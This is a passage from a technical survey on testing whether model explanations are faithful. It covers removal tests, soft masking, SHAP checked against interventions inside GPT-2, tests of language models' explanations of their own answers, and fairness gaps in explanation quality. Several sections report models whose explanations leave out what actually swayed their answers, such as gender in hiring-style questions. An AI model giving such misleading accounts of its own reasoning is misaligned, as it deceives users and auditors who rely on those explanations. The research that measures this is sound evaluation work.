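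That conclusion is sound, but it does not show that blurring made the maps less faithful. If the correct region is a bird's head and the map is a scatter of noisy dots around it, blurring removes detail but makes the ranking more accurate. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it is clearly not faithful. Evaluators who use images should add it to their controls.

### Filling the gaps instead of retraining

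Rong and colleagues address this by making the removed pixels hard to detect. Their method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The neighbours directly beside it each have a weight of 1/6, and the diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all the missing values together.

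Tests of ROAD compared two orders of removal, most important pixels first and least important first. When the removed pixels were filled with a single colour, the rankings of eight attribution methods under the two orders had a correlation of about zero. One version of SmoothGrad came last of four related methods in one order and first in the other. Filling the removed pixels from their neighbours raised the correlation to about 0.6. It also made retraining the model nearly unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Without retraining, evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

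ROAD's more important gain is that it skips retraining, so the evaluator tests the original network. The agreement between the two removal orders is harder to interpret. Removing the important pixels first resembles comprehensiveness and removing them last resembles sufficiency, and those measures ought to disagree for "superb, never dull". Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable. ROAD also removes less information than it appears to, because neighbouring pixels are similar and the fill restores part of what was there. Blurring the maps improved ROAD scores as often as ROAR scores. The method has no obvious equivalent for a loan application, because income has no neighbouring values from which to estimate it.

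### Fine-tuning on what remains

Cai and colleagues still do some retraining, but they keep the highest-ranked features, remove the rest, and check how accurate the network can still be. Redundant features are less of a problem in this test because the attribution only has to identify enough features for the task, not every feature that could be useful. Instead of training a network from scratch, they fine-tune the explained network. In the fastest version they adjust only the final layer, so most of the original network stays the same. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is 100 times faster than full retraining.

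The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR in tests on three sets of small images with 90% of the pixels removed. When the test kept the highest-ranked pixels instead, Integrated Gradients consistently came first. Cai and colleagues see this as support for their test because theory had led them to expect that order.

This reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes the answer the test is supposed to provide. The removed pixels were also set to the same baseline value that Integrated Gradients used, the same advantage that decided the credit-score example. When Integrated Gradients later did no better than random on a transformer called SwinT, Cai and colleagues looked for the fault in the method, not the test. They may be right that the method is at fault. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives both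 features a score of zero because both gradients are zero all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, yet changing either feature alone would change the output. But the test can't establish which methods are faithful if results that match the theory are taken to validate the test and results that don't are taken to reveal a flaw in the method. Running the test on the planted-feature models of Zhou and colleagues would be a better check.

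### Soft masking for text

Deleting words from a sentence also creates strange inputs, so some researchers weaken words instead of removing them. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) masks a fraction of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. In the sufficiency test, more important words keep more of their embeddings.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in how this test compares methods. In the version they study, each word is kept with a probability equal to its attribution, and otherwise its embedding is set to zero. A method that gives every word a high attribution therefore keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for Integrated Gradients,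 and got the better sufficiency score (0.132 against 0.089).

Their repair is to raise all of a method's attributions to a power α, chosen so that the average survival probability equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π, for a text of m words

Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, and the evaluator repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. On two language models and five datasets, random attributions now had the lowest average sufficiency score, as they should, but they still beat at least two real methods on comprehensiveness for each model. Most methods beat random attributions only when the test involved more than half of the text. The repair removes one unfair advantage, but the test is still hard to trust because random attributions can beat real ones.

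This form of soft masking also does not solve the original problem. It randomly keeps or removes each word separately, so every altered text still has whole words missing, and the masking is soft only when averaged over many draws. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may differ from those of natural text.

Developers who train their own model can avoid the problem by including masked inputs in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, so a masked word is a normal input for it. On average, it performs within about 10% of similar-sized models on benchmarks, although those models were trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. Evaluators testing a model that somebody else has already trained can't change how it was trained, so this option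 doesn't help them.

### Checking SHAP against changes inside a language model

An evaluator with full access to a model can also intervene in the middle of its computation. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a list of 32,768 values, most of them zero. These values are called internal features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

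First they trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. Then they used SHAP to score each feature's importance to the probe. Next they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2, setting it to zero or increasing it, and measured the effect on the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If SHAP had found the features that matter, those with the largest scores should have had the largest effects.

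Xie and Al-Moubayed tested 116 features by increasing them one at a time. The correlation between the size of the SHAP value and the size of the effect was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. The correlations for direction (whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful") were not distinguishable from zero for either probe. On the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed much more closely with each other, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among attribution methods cannot replace testing them against interventions, and their results support this.

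The result for direction is less damaging to SHAP than it looks. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, that average is

weight × (the feature's mean in the 2,000 sentences − its mean in 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise. No such average could predict a direction, because the sign of that difference is nearly random. The probe's plain weights, which describe what happens when a feature increases, had a correlation of 0.41 with the effects. As with the loan applicant who wants a higher score, the question was about a slope, whereas SHAP values depend on distance from the average. SHAP values for individual sentences don't cancel out as they do when averaged, and they matched the direction better than the averages,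 though still weakly.

SHAP also explained the probe's output, while the intervention measured changes in GPT-2's output. A probe can find information in a layer that the language model never uses, so an attribution can be completely faithful to the probe and still fail this test. The study is good evidence against using SHAP on a probe to learn what determines a language model's output, but it doesn't show how faithful SHAP is to the probe.

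In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. They either added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from another. SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time for additions and 52% for deletions, where guessing would give 50%. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also contribute, because most of these features are zero in most sentences. A feature that switches off therefore returns to roughly its average value, and a method that measures from the average assigns it little importance.

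### Choosing a removal test

The test should follow from what the explanation asserts:

1. If the explanation asserts that the output depends on the named features, remove them. If it asserts that they are enough, keep them and remove everything else.
2. Take the replacement value from the explanation's own comparison. An attribution measured from the average applicant calls for average values. To compare methods with different baselines, test every method with every baseline and publish all the results, because no single choice is neutral.
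3. Measure how far the altered inputs are from real ones, for instance by the distance to the nearest training example, and show how much of the score comes from the strange ones. A model's owner can also exploit such inputs to mislead an evaluator.
4. Include a random control that removes the same amount in the same shape: scattered pixels and solid blocks for images, and equal numbers of words for text.
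5. Leave the model unchanged if the question is about the model in use. Retrain only to learn which features the data make useful.

The report should also state the step size, how the ranking treats negative attributions, and which output the evaluator measured. Cai and colleagues prove that a feature can raise the raw score for a class but lower its probability, if it raises the scores of rival classes more. The same attribution could therefore pass with one output and fail with the other.

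## Testing the explanations language models give of their own answers

A language model might explain a refused loan by writing that the applicant's finances looked stretched. No single entry on the application form corresponds to that phrase, so an evaluator can't test the explanation by deleting one entry and checking whether the score changes. The model also writes the explanation itself, whereas other methods calculate one from the model, so none of it has to be true of the model.

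In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models tried to tell which answer a seventeen-year-old had written, and explained their mistakes after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations and named the bias behind its errors most fluently. In separate sessions, it was the least accurate of the six and the most confident. One model is weak evidence for a general rule, but this case shows that a model can describe a bias well and still have it.

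Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that it also matters when the model writes the explanation. If a model writes its reasoning first, the answer may depend on that text. Reasons it gives after answering can't have influenced the answer, although they may still describe what did. Only reasons given afterwards are post-hoc explanations, but several studies mix or compare the two.

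### Checking whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer

An evaluator can change a feature of the input that sways the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that a model's reasoning could leave out the cue's influence. They studied reasoning written before the answer, but the method also works for explanations written after it.

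In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. They asked 100 times, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

Atanasova and colleagues ran such tests in bulk by inserting single words into the input. If a word changes the answer but is missing from the new explanation, the explanation fails. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and Qwen2.5-72B is asked whether the text implies that the man is outdoors. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%. The model's explanation was that sweeping the ground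 implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish", a word that a reader would be unlikely to suspect without the experiment.

An explanation that copies out the whole input would pass this test every time. The redaction test used by Madsen and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it doesn't limit how many words the model may black out. Siegel and colleagues therefore compare words that changed the answer with words that didn't:

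score = correlation(influence, mention)

Influence is 1 if the word changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and mention is 1 if the explanation includes the word and 0 otherwise. An explanation that copies the whole input no longer gets any credit, because it mentions words that didn't change the answer as often as words that did.

The correlation still depends on which words the evaluator inserts. Suppose the explanations mention 80% of the inserted words that change the answer and 20% of those that don't. The correlation is 0.41 if 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer, but 0.60 if 50 do. Siegel and colleagues propose another measure that avoids this problem. They prompt the model for explanations of different lengths and plot the rate of mention for words that change the answer against the rate for words that don't. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the explanations carry no information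 about which words mattered. In their tests of 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure.

Single words describe only crudely what influences a hiring decision, so Matton and colleagues tested concepts instead, such as the candidates' ages. A second language model listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question with one concept changed. The researchers then correlated the size of each concept's effect on the answers with how often the explanations cited it. On questions about social bias, explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of safety measures, which nobody had reported for those questions. The method depends on the second model changing one concept without altering the others.

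Developers can also train models to do well on these tests. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning an inserted factor if and only if it changed the answer. After this training, a high score on the same test is weak evidence that the model's other explanations are faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for training step-by-step reasoning that gained 35 points on questions with planted cues but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

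Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They studied reasoning written before the answer, using cues such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. A 13% chance per attempt would be enough to reach 89% over 16 attempts, but a user who read only one explanation would then learn of the cue just 13% of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped when the cue was hidden in the question's formatting. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the stated reasons false, but the omission is what matters to a nurse who lost a job because of his gender.

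### Asking for an edit and trying it

An evaluator can check a counterfactual self-explanation directly by asking the model for an edited input that would change its answer, giving the model that input in a new conversation, and seeing whether the answer changes. The conversation must be new because the model's earlier answer could influence the next one.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on datasets small enough to try every possible input. In one, the model predicts from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers collected the model's answers for all 1,920 combinations, so they could find the smallest edit to any input that would change the answer.

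When asked for any edit that would change the answer, the models succeeded 97% of the time on the income data, but they changed far more than necessary. To raise a house's value above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such an edit is almost certain to work, but it doesn't show where the model's threshold lies. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little, and their success rate on the income data fell to 36%. Across all models and datasets, they found the smallest edit about 15% of the time.

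Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more optimistic. They tested ten models from two families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences like the one about the man sweeping. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points. The edits also left most of the text intact.

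These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measure the size of an edit differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text survived, while Mayne, Kearns and colleagues measured how far the edit went past the point at which the model's answer changes. Replacing "wonderful" with "awful" preserves nearly all of a film review but may take it far past that point. Larger models may also do better because they write better. Any competent writer can turn a favourable review into a hostile one that most classifiers would recognise, without knowing anything about the particular model. Having a different model write the edits would show how much of the success comes from self-knowledge.

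Kalyvas and colleagues also prompted the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits then fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's answer less often, so judging the explanations by how sensible they looked would have favored the worse prompt.

### Measuring whether the explanation improves predictions

Another approach is to give the explanation to someone else and see whether they can now predict the model better. The improvement is called the simulatability gain. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with an obvious flaw, which is that an explanation can simply give away the answer. They grouped explanations by whether a predictor could guess the answer from the explanation alone, measured the gain within each group, and averaged the groups. Later studies mostly avoid the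 flaw by asking for predictions about a different input, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) did in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* The test then works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The evaluator picks a related question, such as the same loan application with a different income.
3. A predictor, who may be a person or another language model, sees the original question and answer and guesses how the model will answer the related question.
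4. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation.
5. The evaluator compares both guesses with the model's actual answer.

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the simulatability gain is 8 points. The normalised gain divides this by the errors that remained without the explanation:

normalised gain = (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.27

The explanations raised accuracy by 8 points, which removed 27% of the errors. The same gain from 90% to 98% would remove 80% of the errors.

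In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most two features, and both came from the dataset, so the evaluators didn't have to invent any people. The models gave their answer and explanation in random order. Averaged over five predictors, the explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which eliminated 11% to 37% of the errors made without them.

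The gain depended on who was predicting:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Stronger predictors gained less from the explanations, even after normalisation. Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model's answer to change. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a change between 17% and 39% of the time without the explanation, and between 12% and 20% of the time with it.

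Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. For GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore available from a model that had only the question and the answer. Such information is useful, but it isn't evidence that a model can report on its own workings.

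Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and gave the explanation that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Across all the moral dilemmas, the normalised gain was only 6%, and for some models it was negative.

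### People, and models that stand in for them

Human predictors may gain much less from a model's explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. They made some of the follow-up questions by changing what a question assumes or implies, for example by turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Language models wrote the rest. Then 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, with and without its explanations, which were either step-by-step reasoning or reasons given afterwards.

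With the explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People's notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that applied to the follow-up question. It could do harm when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the model's next answer.

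Explanations appeared to help language models in the same study far more than they helped people. Reasons given after the answer raised accuracy by about 32 points for a weaker model judge and 16 for a stronger one, and step-by-step reasoning did about equally well. These gains may not be comparable with the human ones, because the model judges could decline to guess and people could not. Some of the improvement may come from the judges declining less often. On questions with two possible answers, the judges also matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time. A gain measured with a language model is therefore poor evidence of what people will learn.

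A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), found that step-by-step reasoning helped to predict a model's answers much more than reasons given afterwards. Three models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for reasons given afterwards. A fixed sentence naming the part of the passage with the highest attribution raised it by 10 to 17 points. However, much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the information it contained about the passage. One model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised the share by an average of 18 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting other models, compared with 24 when it was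 predicting Llama.

A predictor can also do well by ignoring the explanation and solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models could do this when predicting the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the category names scored above 70%, and adding explanations changed little. Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" created another shortcut, because an explanation that only revealed which label meant "surgeon" scored higher than every real concept-based method. The classifiers in this study did not generate their own explanations, but anyone predicting a language model's answers could use the same shortcuts. Poché and colleagues recommend including many cases in which the model is wrong, because solving the task correctly won't predict the model's answer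 in those cases. They also recommend adding, as a control, an explanation that only reveals what the labels mean.

### Why the results look opposed

Suppose a language model screens loan applications mainly by income but refuses borderline applicants of one nationality, and it explains every refusal by citing low income. This explanation helps a reader predict most similar decisions, so the simulatability gain is positive. However, when an evaluator changes a borderline applicant's nationality, the decision changes and the explanation does not mention nationality, so it fails the mention test. Both results are correct, because simulatability gain averages the useful information over many cases, while a single omission is enough to fail the mention test. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the mention test, because an average can hide a small number of discriminatory decisions.

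The edit test requires a more precise explanation than either of the other two tests. If the model tells an applicant that an income of £25,000 would have secured the loan, but the true threshold is £27,000, changing the income to £25,000 won't change the decision and the explanation fails. A predictor given the same explanation would still learn that a higher income helps.

The choice of questions also matters. Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real users, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to explain such behaviour in their own replies, and tested whether the explanations helped other models predict the effect of an edit. The explanations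 helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. With a table of patients, the model only has to say which of a short list of known features matter, whereas in an ordinary conversation it has to find the cause, which could be any phrase in the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. They trained each of two small models to predict how edits would change its own behaviour and the other model's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. This is a reason not to rely much on the small advantage that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found with larger models and a different task, though it doesn't refute their finding.

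### Whether these tests suit language models

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Many of these tests change the input and compare the answers, but the researchers say language models violate the assumptions this requires. The same input can produce different answers on different runs, and a trivial change, such as removing a comma, can alter the answer. A model may also ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, or react to an altered text because it looks unnatural.

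Randomness in a model's answers is a serious problem for any test that runs each input once. If a model outputs "yes" 60% of the time regardless of what the evaluator changes in the input, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. An evaluator who adds a word that has no effect would then conclude in nearly half of all trials that it changed the answer, and would mark the explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

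Repeated runs solve much of the problem of randomness in models' answers. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every version. Mayne, Kang and colleagues calculated how well a perfect predictor could do if it always chose the model's most likely answer. Randomness would limit its normalised gain to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The normalised gain from the explanations was about 35% for each model, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

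Sensitivity to trivial changes is harder to dismiss, but it's partly a fact about the model that a faithful explanation should convey. If the word "greyish" changes an answer, an explanation that cites only the sweeping is misleading, even if the true cause is odd. As a control, the evaluator needs to make several changes that shouldn't matter, such as altering the punctuation, and measure how often the answer changes anyway.

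The objection to altered inputs applies mainly to tests that delete words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues used only real records and let two features vary together, so they did not have to assume that features act separately. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss simulatability, the test against which their argument is weakest. They also accept that a model giving the same answer after the cited words are removed can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, which is the evidence a deletion test is designed to provide.

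Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, for example by giving a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis to weigh. A doctor can assess such arguments without knowing what produced them, but a loan applicant can't assess a model's explanation for refusing the loan without knowing what led to the refusal. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so evaluators who adopt their criterion still have to test for faithfulness.

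## Checking whether explanations are worse for some groups

Most tests of explanations average the results over everyone, which can hide a group whose explanations are poor. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) describe a diagnostic model that is equally bad for both sexes and relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. Explanations for male patients reveal this, so doctors ignore the model and use their own judgement. But explanations for female patients wrongly cite fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

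An evaluator can look for such differences in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of quality that fits what people will use the explanation for.
2. Compute it separately for each group, among people who received the same decision. If one group has more refusals than another, comparing everyone mixes a difference between groups with a difference between decisions.
3. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
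4. Vary the data, the model, the explanation method and the wording one at a time to find the source.

### Two fidelity gaps

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan and colleagues measure quality by fidelity. With F as the fidelity for everyone and Fⱼ as the fidelity for group j, their two gaps are:

largest gap from average = the maximum over j of (F − Fⱼ)

mean gap between groups = the average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups

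Suppose a surrogate matches a lender's decisions for 95% of the 900 applicants in one group and 75% of the 100 in another. It matches 855 + 75 = 930 decisions, so its average fidelity is 93%. The largest gap between a group's fidelity and the average is 18 percentage points, and the gap between the two groups is 20.

With two groups, the worse-served group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population, here 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. If the group of 900 had 75% fidelity and the group of 100 had 95%, the average would be 77% and the larger group would be only 2 points below it, although the groups would still be 20 points apart. An evaluator who reports only the gap from the average can therefore overlook a problem that affects most people.

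The gaps also depend on how the evaluator measures agreement between the surrogate and the model. Accuracy is the share of decisions on which the two agree. AUROC is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to someone the model labels positive than to someone it labels negative. For a decision tree that imitated a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, the gap between the sexes was 1.2 points in accuracy and 8.1 in AUROC. The model predicted the more common outcome for 96% of patients, so a surrogate could match nearly all its decisions while ranking the patients badly.

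### How a surrogate can hide discrimination

Auditors sometimes use a surrogate to check whether a model favours one group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a theorem that shows when this goes wrong. Let D be the difference between two groups' approval rates, and let each person's error be the surrogate's output minus the model's. Then

D(surrogate) − D(model) = mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 2

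The proof writes each surrogate output as the model's output plus an error, and averages within each group.

Suppose a model approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, while its surrogate approves 55% and 50%. The surrogate's mean errors are −5 and +10 points, and this difference of −15 points makes a disparity of 20 points look like one of 5. Overall fidelity may not reveal this, because a surrogate with these approval rates could still match 92.5% of the model's decisions if the groups are the same size.

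The theorem concerns signed errors, in which a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cancel out, whereas accuracy counts both as mistakes. Suppose a model approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and a surrogate gets 10% of each group wrong. If all its mistakes in group 1 are refusals and all its mistakes in group 2 are approvals, it approves 50% of each group, so the disparity disappears even though both accuracy gaps are zero. An auditor checking whether a surrogate preserves discrimination should therefore compare signed errors. The accuracy gap is still worth measuring, because an applicant whose explanation describes the wrong decision is not helped by an opposite mistake about someone else. These distortions can arise by accident, but a model's owner can also seek them out to hide discrimination.

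### Gaps in LIME, SHAP and global surrogates

Balagopalan and colleagues measured the gaps on four datasets. They compared men with women in data on 48,842 adults' incomes and 21,139 intensive care patients, and racial groups in data on 20,427 law students' bar exams and 6,150 defendants' reoffending. For each dataset they trained a linear model (logistic regression) and a neural network with one hidden layer, withholding sex and race from both. They tested the explanations on people left out of the training data, and repeated everything five times.

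| Dataset | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | Decision tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.4 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The table gives the mean gap in accuracy between groups, in percentage points. LIME's gaps were larger for the neural networks than for the linear models, probably because LIME fits a linear surrogate, which can match a linear model almost perfectly for every group.

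For the income network, LIME's largest gap from average was 6.9 points, about a third of the 20.6-point gap between the sexes. Under the rule for two groups, this means the better-served sex made up about a third of the people. Men are the majority in this dataset, so they had the worse explanations. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, model and global surrogate, the largest group had the lowest fidelity in seven and the smallest group had it in six, so an evaluator who checks only minority groups would miss many of these gaps.

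The same LIME surrogates had a gap in signed error of only 0.8 points between men and women. Using them to compare the network's average predicted probabilities for the two groups would therefore give almost the right answer, even though they often placed individual men on the wrong side of the threshold.

SHAP's gaps were zero on every dataset when it used all the features. The test measures whether an explanation reproduces the model's output, which a full set of SHAP values does by construction, so the zero gaps are not evidence that SHAP values are equally useful for men and women. When the researchers kept only some of the features, as people often do to make an explanation readable, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. An evaluator should therefore test the shortened explanation that people will receive.

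To see whether the gaps matter, the researchers simulated an admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations to choose law students. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer judged men and women correctly. The researchers estimate that this could mean over 200 wrong decisions among the 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year. These results depend on their assumption that a poor explanation lowers the officer's chance of being right from 92.8% to 90% when the model is right, and raises it from 65% to 68% when the model is wrong. They acknowledge that the simulation is not evidence that real officers behave this way.

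### Whether better training closes the gaps

LIME's altered copies of a person's record have no real sex or race, so LIME can't simply give more weight to a badly served group. Balagopalan and colleagues instead used Just Train Twice, which fits a surrogate, gives more weight to the copies that the surrogate gets wrong, and fits again. With neural networks, this narrowed the AUROC gap on three of the four datasets and made no difference on the reoffending data. Only the improvement on the income data was statistically significant, and only at a lenient 10% level. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

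For decision trees, repeating the records of smaller groups until all groups were the same size did not help on most datasets. It substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive care patients.

They also retrained the bar exam network to make its predictions more equal between races, and the decision tree's accuracy gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because they had balanced passes and fails in the training data of the original network but not of the retrained one. A network trained with neither the balancing nor the fairness adjustment had a gap of 3.9 points, so the fairer predictions account for about 3 of the 6.6 points. When they pushed equality further, the network predicted a pass for over 99% of students, which leaves almost nothing to explain and lets any surrogate imitate the network equally well for everybody.

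### Other measures of quality

Dai and colleagues tested whether explanations differed between groups in fidelity, stability, consistency (whether a method gives the same answer when run twice on the same person) and sparsity (the number of features with an attribution above a threshold). They applied six explanation methods to a linear model and a neural network on data about German borrowers, Portuguese school pupils and US defendants. Of 162 comparisons, 18.5% showed a statistically significant difference, most often in fidelity and sparsity and only once in consistency.

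Integrated Gradients had significant differences in 33% of its comparisons and SHAP in 30%, against 11% for LIME. This reverses the ranking in Balagopalan and colleagues' tests because the two studies measure fidelity differently. Dai and colleagues add slight noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five and record how much the model's output changes. A large change means that the explanation left out something important. SHAP values can add up perfectly and still fail this test. If the model uses ten features for one group and three for another, any explanation can fail for the first group because its top five leave out some of the features the model uses.

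For the linear models, Dai and colleagues also checked how many of an explanation's top five features were among the five with the largest weights. On the German credit data, this number differed significantly between the sexes for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. But SHAP values also depend on how far a person is from the average, so a correct SHAP ranking need not match the ranking by weight. If women's incomes are further from the average than men's, SHAP values will depart from the weights differently for women and men, even though both sets of values are correct. An evaluator has to decide what an explanation is supposed to measure before comparing groups, or they will mistake differences between people for differences in explanation quality.

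### Gender and language models

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They tested six attribution methods on five language models, GPT-2 and four relatives of BERT, using seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to small changes. The two versions of their main dataset, GECO, contain 1,610 pairs of sentences that are identical except for gendered words such as "she" and "he". The model has to identify which gender a sentence describes. They also used pairs of sentences about stereotypes, and the records of US defendants written out as text.

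Of 5,040 runs, 72% had a statistically significant gender difference. In 55%, the difference was also at least a fifth of the scores' standard deviation, a common threshold for an effect worth noticing. This share varied by method, from 49% for Integrated Gradients to 60% for a variant that multiplies its values by the input.

Language models learn stereotypes from the text they train on, so the differences might come from the models and not from the explanation methods. As a control, Dhaini and colleagues gave BERT and GPT-2 random weights and trained them only on GECO, in which the male and female sentences match exactly. More than 80% of runs still had significant differences. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the differences.

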